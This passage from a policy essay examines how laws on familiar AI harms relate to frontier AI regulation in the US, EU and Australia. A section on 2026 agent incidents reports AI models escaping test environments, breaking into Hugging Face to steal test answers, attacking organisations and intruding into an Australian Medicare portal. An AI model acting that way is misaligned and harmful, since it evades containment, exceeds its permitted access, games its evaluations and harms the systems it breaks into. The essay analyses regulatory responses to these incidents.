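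Campaigners may have good reasons to talk about familiar harms even if the public can worry about several things at once. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They find that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, a group that fears loss of control of AI will get more support by talking about teenage loneliness, but the resulting law may then address loneliness instead. That would be a result of the group's own tactics, not of voters being distracted.

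Legislators' time is also more limited than the public's concern. A committee that spends a month on age checks cannot spend it on biological weapons, and a survey experiment cannot measure that effect. State laws offer a rough check. California and New York, the two states that went furthest on familiar harms, each passed both a chatbot law and a frontier AI law in 2025, so working on one subject did not stop them from legislating on the other. However, both states have large legislative staffs and Democratic majorities that favour regulating technology companies, which could explain why they passed both laws.

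In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A month later, they introduced the GUARD Act on children and chatbots. Neither bill has become law. Congress also failed to pass the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), so its difficulty in passing any technology law explains the lack of a frontier AI law better than a preoccupation with children does.

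### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The Next Web called the incident the first documented case of its kind. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

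The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models days after OpenAI's disclosure. Later in August Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, warned that models were escaping their test environments (OECD, *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, which Virkkunen announced in October (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

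The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) both describe doubts about the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

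This gap comes from product safety law, in which a manufacturer's duties begin when it sells something, although it resembles the mistake that the "wrong target" view predicts. That timing suits a toaster, but an AI agent with an internet connection can cause harm while it is still in the laboratory. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite critics who made a similar point about the AI Act in 2022, and research which found that rules on AI concentrate on the stages after deployment. Legislators had listed loss of control among the dangers, but they chose a legal form designed for harms that occur once customers have the product.

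California's law has a different weakness, which lies in how it defines a critical safety incident. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the definition includes loss of control of a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody died at Hugging Face. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether stealing test answers qualifies. However, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, according to the California Legislature's summary. California therefore has at least some rules that apply before release, which the EU may lack.

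Australia had no frontier law when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites in June 2026. The agent was researching public medical spending when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance programme. OpenAI said it learned of this only in August, and it told the government in September. The agent had not reached patient records, but the break-in was one of at least four intrusions into Australian government sites. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that the models had done this during internal training and evaluation.

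Before the breach became public, much of the Australian government's AI policy dealt with artists and consumers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had said that artists should decide whether companies could train AI on their work. In its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the government promised to make AI work better for Australians, including young people. Ministers had also set up an AI Safety Institute and were already planning AI laws from 2027.

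After OpenAI's Medicare breach, the Australian government commissioned a quick review by its own officials and accepted all 18 of their recommendations on 10 November. Albanese announced that companies would have to report breaches and misbehaving models, and that a new regulator would oversee security while companies developed and used AI systems (The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026)). Officials also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

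Much of this is still at the proposal stage. Under the recommendations, the government would "consider" compulsory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no rule or starting date. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027, when public interest may have declined, as Downs would have expected.

Albanese said that the direct effects of the breach had been minor. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, said that the breach mattered less for its immediate impact than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness, and called it a "galvanising opportunity". The review found that OpenAI had disclosed the breach too late and in the wrong way, and that the government's procedures were designed for malicious hackers and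 did not suit a novel incident. The breach fits Birkland's idea of a potential focusing event, even though it did little harm. It also suggests how a frontier risk can overcome the usual lack of victims, since here the government was itself the victim.

The link with social media is indirect. Australia had already banned under-16s from social media, over American objections, and planned to make platforms responsible for their users' safety. Johanna Weaver, a former Australian cyber negotiator, thought this record put the country in a position to lead on AI. That could be a spillover, because a government that has already gone through one dispute with Washington may be less afraid of another. But The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) also reports that Australia had refused AI companies an exemption from copyright law and was escalating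 its rhetoric before the breach came to light. A general willingness to regulate foreign technology companies would also explain all of these policies.

The likely reporting rule also has a closer model than the teenage social media ban. It would resemble recent Australian laws that give companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion into their systems, so the government is copying its cybersecurity law to address a cybersecurity problem.

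### Whether laws on familiar harms prepare the way

Even if chatbot laws don't reach frontier AI, supporters of the "more scrutiny" view can argue that a law on a familiar harm gives legislators experience, creates officials who know the companies, and brings together groups that will later support rules on less familiar dangers. This can happen even if nobody intended it when the first law passed.

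The AI Act is the best example. Its first version dealt largely with ordinary uses of AI such as recruitment and credit. When ChatGPT appeared, legislators could add rules for general-purpose models to a text already halfway through the legislative process. Congress had no such bill in 2022 and still has no frontier law. The Commission also had staff supervising online platforms under the Digital Services Act, in the same department as the AI Office. After the agents escaped in the summer of 2026, the Commission took about two and a half months to disclose that it had questioned the companies. Australia, which started without a law, will need until at least 2027.

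Organisations have moved in the same direction. Encode, a youth group that began in 2020 by opposing a biased algorithm in California's courts, later sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members mainly feared AI copies of their faces and voices, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. These are only two examples, and Encode's first campaign was about an algorithm, not social media. But they show that people who are angry about a present harm can be recruited to support a law against a hypothetical one.

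Senator Blackburn refused to support a five-year ban on state AI laws because she wanted to protect children and musicians and was frustrated over an unfinished social media bill. Her refusal may have done the most to protect the frontier rules. When the Senate removed the ban, SB 53 was still before the California Legislature and the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. The ban would have put both bills, which address biological weapons and loss of control, at risk.

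A coalition built around child safety can also stop supporting rules on frontier AI, though. Trump's executive order of December 2025 promised to spare state laws on child safety but made no such promise for laws on frontier models. If Congress adopted a similar compromise, many child safety groups would have what they wanted and little reason to keep fighting for SB 53. The popularity of child safety would then make it easier to remove the laws on frontier models.

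Outside the EU, governments have mostly not given frontier AI to the officials who deal with social media, which is a problem for the argument about agencies. California chose its emergency office, and New York chose its financial regulator, which already requires banks to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. Australia plans a new body that will rely on the AI Safety Institute for testing. These choices make sense because checking that a chatbot reminds users to take a break requires little technical skill, whereas finding out whether a model can escape from a test requires researchers whom AI companies also want to hire. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where such people were in the Australian government's plan.

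Enforcing older digital laws can also reduce the political goodwill that regulators need for AI. In 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its rules for large online platforms, and the Trump administration's criticism of European digital law grew. Tech Policy Press reports that researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its new AI powers "with confidence and resolve". The Commission can use the investigators and procedures from its platform work against OpenAI and Anthropic, but that work has also antagonized the Trump administration before the first AI investigation begins.
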